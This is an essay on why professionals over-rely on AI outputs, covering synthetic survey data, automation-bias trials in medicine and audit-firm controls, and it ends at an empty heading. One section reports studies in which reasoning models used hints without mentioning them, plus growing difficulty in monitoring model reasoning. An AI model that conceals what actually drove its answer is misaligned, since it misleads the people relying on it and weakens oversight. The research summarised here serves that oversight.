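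Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, tested whether ChatGPT could stand in for survey respondents. They had it rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" and compared the ratings with those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. The averages were close, but the synthetic answers varied less than real ones, and the relationships between a person's characteristics and their ratings often differed significantly from those in the real survey. Small changes in the prompt altered the spread of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

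An invented example shows how the average can hide the rest. Suppose that half the population is under 40, and a survey asks everyone to rate a policy from 0 to 100:

| | Real respondents | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, under 40 | 80 | 55 |
| Average rating, 40 and over | 20 | 45 |
| Average rating, everyone | 50 | 50 |
| Gap between the age groups | 60 | 10 |

The synthetic figures would suit a newspaper that wants only the overall average, but a campaign that wants to know whom to persuade would miss a bitter division between generations. If the two figures were swapped, the average would still be 50, but the campaign would target the wrong group.

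Collecting more synthetic answers does not help much. Let B be the difference between the model's long-run average and the public's, σ the standard deviation of the model's answers (a measure of their spread), and n the number of independent answers. The expected squared error of the synthetic average is

B² + σ²/n.

If B is 5 points and σ is 15, the typical error is about 5.2 points with 100 answers and 5.0 points with 10,000. An ordinary margin of error includes only the second term, so with 10,000 answers it would be about 0.3 points. The low variation can also lead researchers to plan surveys that are too small. The number of people a survey needs for a given precision rises with the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who estimates that deviation from synthetic answers half as spread out as real ones will recruit only a quarter of the people required.

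Giving the model more information about each person has had mixed results. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulated versions of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, tested such simulations more broadly, in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and those of their digital twins averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers again varied too little. Detailed personal data improved predictions of how people differ from each other but did not substantially improve predictions of population averages. The twins also worked better for people with more education, higher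 incomes and moderate politics.

The two results are hard to compare directly because one is a ratio of accuracies and the other is a correlation. Together they suggest that a synthetic panel may be useful for testing a questionnaire, or for predicting the kinds of answers that someone has already checked against real people. It is a poor way to learn about groups that are already hard to survey.

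### Did you write this?

Judge Schopf also asked Copilot, "are you reliable". It replied "[y]ou bet" and recommended checking with experts on critical matters. The judge inferred that Copilot's developers recognise the need for a trained human to supervise it. The recommendation was sensible, but the reply did not show whether Copilot was reliable, because it could have given the same answer after a right or wrong calculation. The three different totals were much better evidence of its reliability than its own answer.

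Some teachers have made a similar mistake by asking a chatbot whether it wrote a student's essay. A chatbot works from the current conversation, its training, and any tools or saved notes the product gives it, which normally don't include a student's conversations on another account. Its answer may be a guess based on how much the prose resembles a chatbot's, or it may repeat the suggestion in the question.

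In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce told students that he had put their essays into ChatGPT twice and had given no credit for any essay that both responses attributed to ChatGPT. Klee (2023) reported the case for *Rolling Stone* in *Professor Flunks All His Students After ChatGPT Falsely Claims It Wrote Their Papers*. The university later said that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation because of the accusations. It cleared several students, and one admitted using ChatGPT in the course.

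Asking the chatbot twice adds no evidence if its answer doesn't depend on who wrote the essay. Suppose it says yes to 80% of essays, whether a student or a machine wrote them. If its two answers are independent, it will say yes twice to 64% of the essays in each group, so two yeses don't change the odds that a machine wrote the essay. The student's admission doesn't show that the method works either, since anyone who accuses most of a class will probably accuse somebody who used the tool.

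The instructor could have discovered the problem by submitting a few essays from before ChatGPT existed. More capable models have the same problem because they still lack a record of who wrote what. A developer could search its own logs, or give the chatbot a tool that detects a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in text from that developer's models. The chatbot would then be reporting the result of a real test, but that test could not identify text from other companies' models.

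### Clinicians who bring their own tools

Choosing the wrong tool for a question could do more harm in a hospital than in a classroom. Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, surveyed medical students, doctors and advanced practice staff, such as nurse practitioners, at a medical college and hospital in Tucson, Arizona. They asked about AI tools that the institutions did not provide, manage or govern. Of the 44 people who completed the survey, 43 had used such tools for work in the previous six months.

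More than 60% of respondents used AI to write emails or messages and to draft letters, memos or reports. Respondents who spent more of their time on clinical work frequently used AI for help with diagnosis and clinical decisions. Conversational tools such as ChatGPT and specialised tools for diagnosis or decision support had 28 users each.

The figure of 43 out of 44 is weak evidence about clinicians in general. The researchers emailed about 2,000 people once, and only 2.2% completed the survey. People who use AI may well have been more likely to answer. The true share among those emailed would be about 2% if none of the others used these tools, and nearly 100% if all of them did. The survey does establish that the practice exists at this centre and extends to diagnosis.

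Pungitore and Mosier's survey does not establish that anyone used a tool badly, and they state that they did not assess whether the use was appropriate. "Non-institutional" describes who supplied a tool, not what its makers designed it for. OpenEvidence, one of the survey's examples of decision support, is a product for clinicians, so a doctor who looks up a treatment with it may be using it exactly as intended, even if the hospital has never approved it. A doctor who asks a general chatbot to interpret a patient's symptoms may be using it outside its intended purpose. The survey asked about tools and tasks separately, so its results don't show which tools people used for diagnosis.

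A hospital that supplies a tool can decide which questions it is for, test it on those questions and tell staff where it fails. Clinicians who use their own tools have to do that work alone, between patients, and the hospital may not learn that they used one in a decision until something goes wrong.

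## Why do professionals rely on such outputs, and what helps?

Professionals also rely too much on tools that their employer has tested and approved. This has at least four causes: people tend to defer to machines, they take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy, they lack the time to check, and an output loses its caveats as it passes from one reader to the next. A remedy for one cause may not address the others.

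### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias became a problem in aviation before it did in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the design of the best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

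| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping radiologists. But wrong advice also does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI advice.

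Experience may fully protect some readers from being misled by AI, but the evidence is weak. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 either way. However, the study had few readers, and the experts studied by Dratsch and colleagues were not immune.

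In their mammogram study, Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a more accurate tool, whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Adopting a wrong prediction made the pathologists' diagnosis worse in 12 observations, about a tenth of the times they saw one, and the AI improved their diagnoses more often than it worsened them. Rare errors can still injure patients, but the mammogram figures are a poor guide to how often they do.

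Language models produce the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and half of the cases had no planted error. The average difference therefore probably understates how much reading a wrong suggestion harmed a doctor's reasoning.

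*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers did little better than chance at telling from the doctors' notes which patients had used it. This is somewhat reassuring, because the doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

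### Taking fluency for accuracy

A language model writes confident paragraphs, which can impress readers more than a radiology tool's mark on a scan. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. Most participants could not have answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to judge largely by the text.

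The researchers used the *area under the curve* (AUC) to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities thus contained useful information about the answers' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

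The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Some were long (a median of 115 words for one model), some were short, and some stated only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right (the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones).

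The participants were members of the public, and specialists may be harder to impress. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias among clinicians, but found no study that tested this directly. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias, and three recalled cases in which an output had nearly swayed them. The trainees also thought a GP with no colleague nearby to ask was more likely to accept a suggestion without checking it.

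### Too little time to check

Skipping a check can be a sensible decision. If a tool is wrong once in 20 outputs and each check takes ten minutes, a professional spends an average of 200 minutes checking for each error found. If the error rate falls to one in 100, that average rises to nearly 17 hours. Few hospitals or audit firms give staff that much time, so professionals will probably check better tools less, even if each remaining error is just as serious.

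According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of automation research that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to attend to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify. Both groups of doctors in the Pakistan trial had 75 minutes, so the trial can't show whether a tighter deadline would have made things worse.

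Time pressure matters particularly when a tool is used outside its purpose, because checking for this problem often means doing the original job. To find out what the lease summary omits, an auditor has to read the contracts, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### Lost caveats

An output's limits may be clearly stated at first but left out by the time it reaches the person who acts on it. In Kimberlee Williams's case, software had "suggested" her, but two police forces heard only that someone had "recognized" her. A person removed the caveat in that case, but a language model can also remove one.

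In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways a summary can widen a conclusion. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 60 of 80 patients. A summary might turn this into a claim about patients in general, put it in the present tense ("the drug lowers blood pressure"), or recommend prescribing the drug.

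Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to state broad conclusions; the exceptions were the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a simple request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. In a separate comparison on full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by experts for a medical journal's digest.

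The test is a little strict, since a change of tense alone counts as widening and many readers would not notice it. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier. But the mistake matters because such a summary can describe what the researchers did accurately and still lead a doctor to treat a patient unlike anyone in the trial.

The more times an output is passed on, the more likely its caveats are to be lost. If each of four hand-offs keeps a caveat 80% of the time, it reaches the last reader only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that when AI agents work within business processes, further steps can build on a poor judgement. If no person reads the intermediate outputs, nobody will know what they left out.

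### Right answers put to the wrong use

Nearly all of these experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer, whereas the lease auditor had a correct one. A radiologist can catch a wrong suggestion by looking harder at the mammogram, but a closer look at the leases would not have helped the auditor. Automation bias probably affects both situations, but the effect sizes may be quite different.

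*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) is the closest test. Its 752 participants played hiring managers. They made a decision about each candidate, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. The AI's recommendation could therefore be reasonable given the ratings it had but still be the wrong hiring decision.

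The extra rating helped people make correct decisions, but it helped less when they also saw the AI's reasoning. The share of correct decisions rose by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the recommendation, by 16.2 points among those who also saw a short version of the reasoning, and by 15.0 points among those who saw a long version. Once they had the extra rating, people who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI in about 81% of decisions, compared with 77% for those who saw none. The reasoning could not have addressed personality fit, yet it made people give their own knowledge less weight.

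The loss of two or three points is small compared with the gain of 18, so people who know what an output lacks can mostly correct for it, but the lease auditor did not know. Researchers could test that situation by giving auditors an accurate lease summary, labeling it "lease clauses only" for half of them, and counting how many in each group then search for provisions. They should include some tasks for which the summary is enough, to see whether the label also causes needless work.

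Such tests may be rare partly because experimenters need a right answer to score people against, and choose one that is easy to measure. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) offers researchers a framework for checking whether that answer is only a proxy. In one experiment it examines, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to act as admissions officers and predict business students' "success", measured by their rank among their peers. A participant who rejected the algorithm's forecast because success means more than rank would have scored badly.

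### The opposite mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues, who were studying under-use, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Doctors also leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 US doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

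A remedy that only makes people more suspicious would make this worse. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree about 100 patients, and the tool is right about 70 of them and the doctor about 30. With invented rates of following the tool, the results are:

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60% | 60% | 54 |
| Blanket warning | 40% | 40% | 46 |
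| Help in telling right from wrong | 70% | 40% | 67 |

The warning cuts harmful reliance by a third but also loses eight correct answers. A good remedy widens the gap between the first two columns. An experiment has to report both columns, because a fall in reliance alone could match either the second row or the third.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. They had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each before and after seeing the assistant's answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who were initially wrong switched to the right answer 64% of the time when the assistant was right, and doctors who were initially right kept their answer 65% of the time when the assistant was wrong.

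The citations strongly influenced whether doctors followed the assistant's advice. Doctors adopted correct advice 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% if they saw no support. But when the assistant was wrong, they kept their own correct answers only 35% of the time if they saw support, compared with 92% if they saw none. The second comparison covers only 48 decisions, and doctors inclined to agree with an answer may have judged its sources more favorably. The citations were still informative, since the assistant was right on 93% of the questions with a supporting source and 66% of the others.

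Experts can also miss most errors while raising few false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted mistakes in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the mistakes and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If they had objected more readily, they would have caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct ratings.

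### Warnings and training

General warnings have a poor record. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Such a warning gives readers no way to tell which outputs to doubt. The hiring experiment suggests that specific warnings are more useful. Its participants learned exactly what the AI lacked and also had the missing fact, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

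There is little evidence on how much training helps. All 44 doctors in the trial with planted errors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, and the errors still lowered their scores. Training therefore doesn't make doctors immune, but the trial can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group for comparison.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports more encouraging results from a trial in Pakistan, where trained doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The adjusted gain of 27.5 points is far larger than the two points in Goh and colleagues' trial, but the difference may not be due to the training. The trials took place in different countries, and the unaided doctors in Pakistan scored over 30 points lower than those in the United States, so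 they had much more room to improve. The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it, so training had not eliminated under-use.

A course on how language models fail probably would not have helped the lease auditor, who had no reason to think this model had failed. Training on a particular tool, including examples of conclusions its output cannot support, seems more promising, but none of these trials tested it.

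### Showing uncertainty

Statements of uncertainty are more helpful when they vary from one output to the next. When Steyvers and colleagues looked at answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure" for low confidence, for example), people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these answers from data they already had rather than running a new trial. The matched wording also did not improve people's own answers, because they usually didn't know enough to do better than the model even when they had learned to distrust it.

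Professionals may be able to act on such a signal. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, averaged from three other language models' assessments. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

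This remedy had the best result of those here that were tested on doctors with planted errors, because the signal showed the doctors where to look. But the trial can't show whether the light or the benchmark figure produced that result. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because several models can make the same natural error.

A traffic light of this kind would not help with the lease summary, because the other models would rate the summary as accurate and the auditor would see a green light.

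### Deciding first

Some designs ask people to commit to a judgement before they see the output, so that they can compare the two. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a family of techniques that make people stop and think. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises research on these techniques, which may reduce over-reliance but take more effort. People may also dislike them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

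Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is not enough to prevent errors. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all wrote down an answer before seeing the assistant's, and still gave up correct answers for wrong advice about a third of the time. The participants in the hiring experiment also decided first, and the AI's reasoning still made them rely less on what they knew. Deciding first may have prevented some harm, but neither experiment tested this by including a group that saw the AI's answer straight away.

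Forming a hypothesis first may also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, cites earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, as *AI Consilium* (2026) reports.

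When using a tool outside its purpose, it would make more sense to commit to a question first than to an answer. Before opening the summary, the auditor could write down what they need to find out ("does any contract require a provision?") and what evidence would settle it. It might then be obvious that the summary wasn't made to answer that question. This takes a minute and leaves a record that a reviewer can check, though nobody seems to have tested it in a trial.

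### The case for explanations

An explanation should let an expert follow the argument and find the faulty step. An experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, published in 2026, is good evidence for this. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

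The list did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists then followed its top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because seeing five named options made them think nothing was missing. When GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning instead, they followed a wrong diagnosis only about 30% of the time.

However, radiologists who saw hardly any explanation also followed wrong diagnoses just 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning made them no better at rejecting errors than a bare answer did. Part of the reasoning's advantage came from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant.

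Professionals may judge an AI system's outputs better when they can check its steps. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a system that used tools with one that only reasoned. With both systems, physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones, but they made fewer of these mistakes with the tool-using system, whose steps they could verify.

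### Explanations that persuade

Non-experts can't easily check the steps. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. The table's last column combines the other two because half of the answers were right.

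| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The researchers' figures are more favourable to reasoning than their conclusion, which is that reasoning persuades without informing and that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right from wrong. Reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, so people made as many correct judgements with it as with the two-sided arguments. If the same rates held for a tool that is right 90% of the time, people would judge 73% of its answers correctly with the full reasoning and 66% with the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments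 would still be better wherever accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the general pattern fits other research. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without weighing its content.

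People may also misread a model's reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants answered questions about which parts of a model's reasoning had influenced which others. They got 29% right, and a scientific background made no difference.

### What the reasoning leaves out

Even a careful reader will go wrong if the stated reasoning omits what actually drove the answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the real influences. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this with hints:

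1. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question.
2. They asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark by the user that the answer is probably C.
3. They picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer.
4. They counted how often the stated reasoning mentioned the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is a poor sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

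Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and found faithfulness rates from 40% to 90%. Low faithfulness is therefore not inevitable, although the method of deciding what counts as a mention can shift the results by about 13 points. Models admitted following a user's suggestion 54% of the time, which is below most of these averages. By a simple keyword count, they acknowledged hints in about 87% of their working notes but in only 29% of their final answers. A professional who reads only the final answer could therefore miss an influence that appears in the working notes.

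Such an omission could easily matter in an audit. Suppose an auditor tells a chatbot that a contract looks immaterial and asks for an assessment. The chatbot agrees and gives three accounting reasons. If it agreed mainly because of the auditor's remark, the reasons would only look like independent support for the auditor's own opinion.

Hint tests look for failures, and explanations can still be informative on ordinary questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do next. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, with and without reading the explanation. If its accuracy is A without the explanation and B with it, the score is

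(B − A) / (1 − A),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 80% would score a third.

Explanations from 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. They also helped the predicting models more than other models' explanations of the same answers did, even when those other models were stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 explained that it would let a car hit four men because it preferred not to intervene, but it intervened when the researchers swapped the men and women in the scenario.

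These results are compatible with the hint studies, because a model can describe its usual criteria fairly well and still leave out an influence it has no good reason to follow. Newer models may be harder to interpret. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported growing difficulties in monitoring their latest models' reasoning.

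Showing a tool's reasoning, as the FRC advises, could still help when the tool is used outside its purpose, if the reasoning reveals what task the tool was given. An auditor who reads that the tool searched each contract for lease clauses may realise that it did not search for anything else. The firm could get the same benefit more easily by displaying the instruction it gave the tool, and this wouldn't depend on the model's account of its reasoning being accurate.

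## How can an audit firm keep an output within its purpose?

An audit firm can control which uses of a tool it approves, who writes the prompts, and what staff learn about the tool's limits. The FRC's March 2026 guidance shows how such controls might work together in two extended hypothetical examples, one about board minutes and the other about customer contracts. According to the FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the regulator was setting out good practice, not responding to quality problems it had found. The examples therefore illustrate what a careful firm might do, but they are not evidence that these controls work.

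### A summary of board minutes

Auditors often read the minutes of a company's board meetings for signs of risk, such as a lawsuit or a plan to sell a division. In the FRC's example, a firm builds a tool that summarises the minutes and picks out what matters most to the auditor.

1. Software splits the minutes into sections and gives each section a permanent reference.
2. A language model summarises each meeting separately.
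3. The model looks through all the minutes for themes that emerge only over the whole period.
4. It combines the results into a final summary, citing the section behind each point.

The firm's specialists write the prompts. They instruct the model to include any matter whose relevance is unclear, but nothing that isn't in the minutes. An auditor who wants to change a prompt can consult a central technical team.

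The auditor still has to read the minutes, so the tool saves much less time than it might have. But the summary can direct the auditor's attention and include something they would have missed. The firm in the example considered a more complex system that might have made the full reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models could consistently produce good enough summaries.

Reading the minutes will reveal what the summary left out, but it won't prevent the main misuse the FRC identifies, in which an auditor treats the summary as a complete account of the company's year and skips other risk assessment work. Suppose a sales manager promised a customer a large refund by email, and the board never heard about it. The summary correctly omits the refund because the minutes do, so an auditor who compares the two will find nothing wrong. The firm's only control against this mistake is training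 and guidance on what the summary covers and how it fits into a full risk assessment.

### Choosing which contracts to test

Auditors often check a company's revenue by testing a sample of its contracts, and they want the sample to include the contracts whose revenue the company is most likely to have recorded wrongly. The FRC's other example is a tool that chooses this sample. A language model searches each contract for specified content. Some terms, such as a refund clause or a contract length over a set limit, always count as risk indicators. Others require judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods or services gradually, and the model evaluates each of these with a separate prompt. An ordinary calculation then turns the indicators into a risk score. Every contract that scores above a threshold goes into the sample for *substantive testing*, or checking the company's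 accounting in detail.

The model refers uncertain cases to a person, and the auditor considers whether the results as a whole fit their understanding of the company, but nobody reviews each contract's classification. The FRC reasons that because people seldom intervene, the tool's test results are a good guide to its performance in real audits. This is true only if the test contracts resemble the client's. The firm therefore tests the tool on contracts from different sectors and with different terminology, and sets criteria that an audit must meet before the team may use the tool.

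The FRC names three ways an auditor could misuse the results:

- The auditor misreads the output and runs tests that have nothing to do with the contract's actual risks.
- The auditor doesn't understand which tests the indicators call for.
- The auditor assumes that they have no responsibilities for contracts below the threshold. In fact, while testing the selected contracts, they must watch for signs that the others are riskier than expected.

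To prevent irrelevant tests, the firm builds the tool to show which indicators it found in each contract. It relies on training and guidance to prevent the other two mistakes.

### What an auditor can conclude from the flags

Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, of which 50 carry a high risk of misstated revenue. The tool flags 100 contracts and catches 40 of the risky ones. (The numbers are invented.)

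| | Risky | Not risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A flagged contract has a 40% chance of being risky, compared with about 1% for an unflagged one. A random sample of 100 would include only five risky contracts on average and miss the other 45. The auditor can therefore conclude that the tool's sample is much better for finding errors. If the 100 flagged contracts pass their tests, that is good evidence about those contracts, which include most of the risky ones.

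The auditor can't conclude that the 900 unflagged contracts are all safe, because ten of them are risky. A flag also doesn't mean the company made a mistake, because sixty of the flagged contracts aren't risky and the company may have accounted correctly for the rest.

Applying the sample's error rate to all the contracts would also be wrong, because the tool chose the sample for risk and it doesn't represent the rest. Suppose that one in five risky contracts is misstated and no others are, and that the auditor finds eight misstatements among the 100 flagged contracts. Applying that 8% rate to all 1,000 contracts would give an estimate of 80 misstatements, when there are only ten. Assuming that the other 900 contracts have no misstatements would be wrong too, since they contain the remaining two.

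In a real audit, nobody knows how many risky contracts the tool missed. The auditor could check a random sample of the unflagged ones, but a sample of 60 would have only an even chance of including any of the ten missed contracts. A sample of about 230 would raise that chance to 95%. Alternatively, the firm could lower the threshold. If the tool then flagged 200 contracts and caught 46 of the risky ones, the auditor would have to test 100 more contracts to cover six more risky ones.

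Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the other evidence about revenue. The firm in the FRC's example first decides how much assurance it needs that revenue is free of material misstatement. It then considers how much of that assurance its other procedures provide, and uses professional judgement to decide how good the tool's selection has to be. If the firm overestimates the tool, its methodology will be flawed even if every auditor follows it.

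The contracts in the sample can sometimes reveal a problem with the others. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving journals, the entries in a company's accounts. A tool flags some journals because their values are unusual for entries with the same description posted at that time. The audit team finds that the values are correct, and realises that the *unflagged* journals with that description may be the unusual ones. It investigates those and finds genuine transactions with the wrong descriptions. The team discovers this because the firm's methodology requires it to understand why the tool flagged each item.

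This won't always work. If the contract tool overlooks refund clauses because the company calls refunds "goodwill credits", the flagged contracts may contain no trace of the problem.

### Approval for one use at a time

A firm approves, or *certifies*, a tool for one use case at a time. Approval to use the contract tool to choose contracts for revenue testing would not cover using it to search the same documents for clean-up obligations. Firms can decide how broadly to define a use case, but a broader definition requires more testing for the same level of assurance.

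The tests can include ordinary cases, unusual ones, a diverse mix, and cases that probe known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Reasons to certify a tool again include a materially different use, an update that changes its performance, problems in use, new auditing standards, and the passage of time.

Prewritten prompts make certification more informative because a firm can evaluate them before it approves a tool, which it can't do with prompts that auditors write later. The FRC suggests that a firm might control use more tightly if its tests covered only a few prompts, if a pilot showed teams using the tool in the wrong situations, or if reviewers could not reliably spot errors.

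An output can also be put to a new use after the audit team has finished with it. In November 2026 the FRC published guidance on the independence risks of sharing insights from AI and other technology with the companies that firms audit. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that the guidance explains existing ethical requirements and adds no new ones. One risk is that an auditor who regularly offers insights on unrelated topics may seem too close to management.

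Sharing an output can also lead people to use it for a purpose for which it isn't valid. Suppose an auditor gives management the contract risk scores, and management uses them to decide which customers to drop. The firm designed the scores to find contracts that are hard to account for, and some of those contracts may be very profitable.

### Which controls address misuse?

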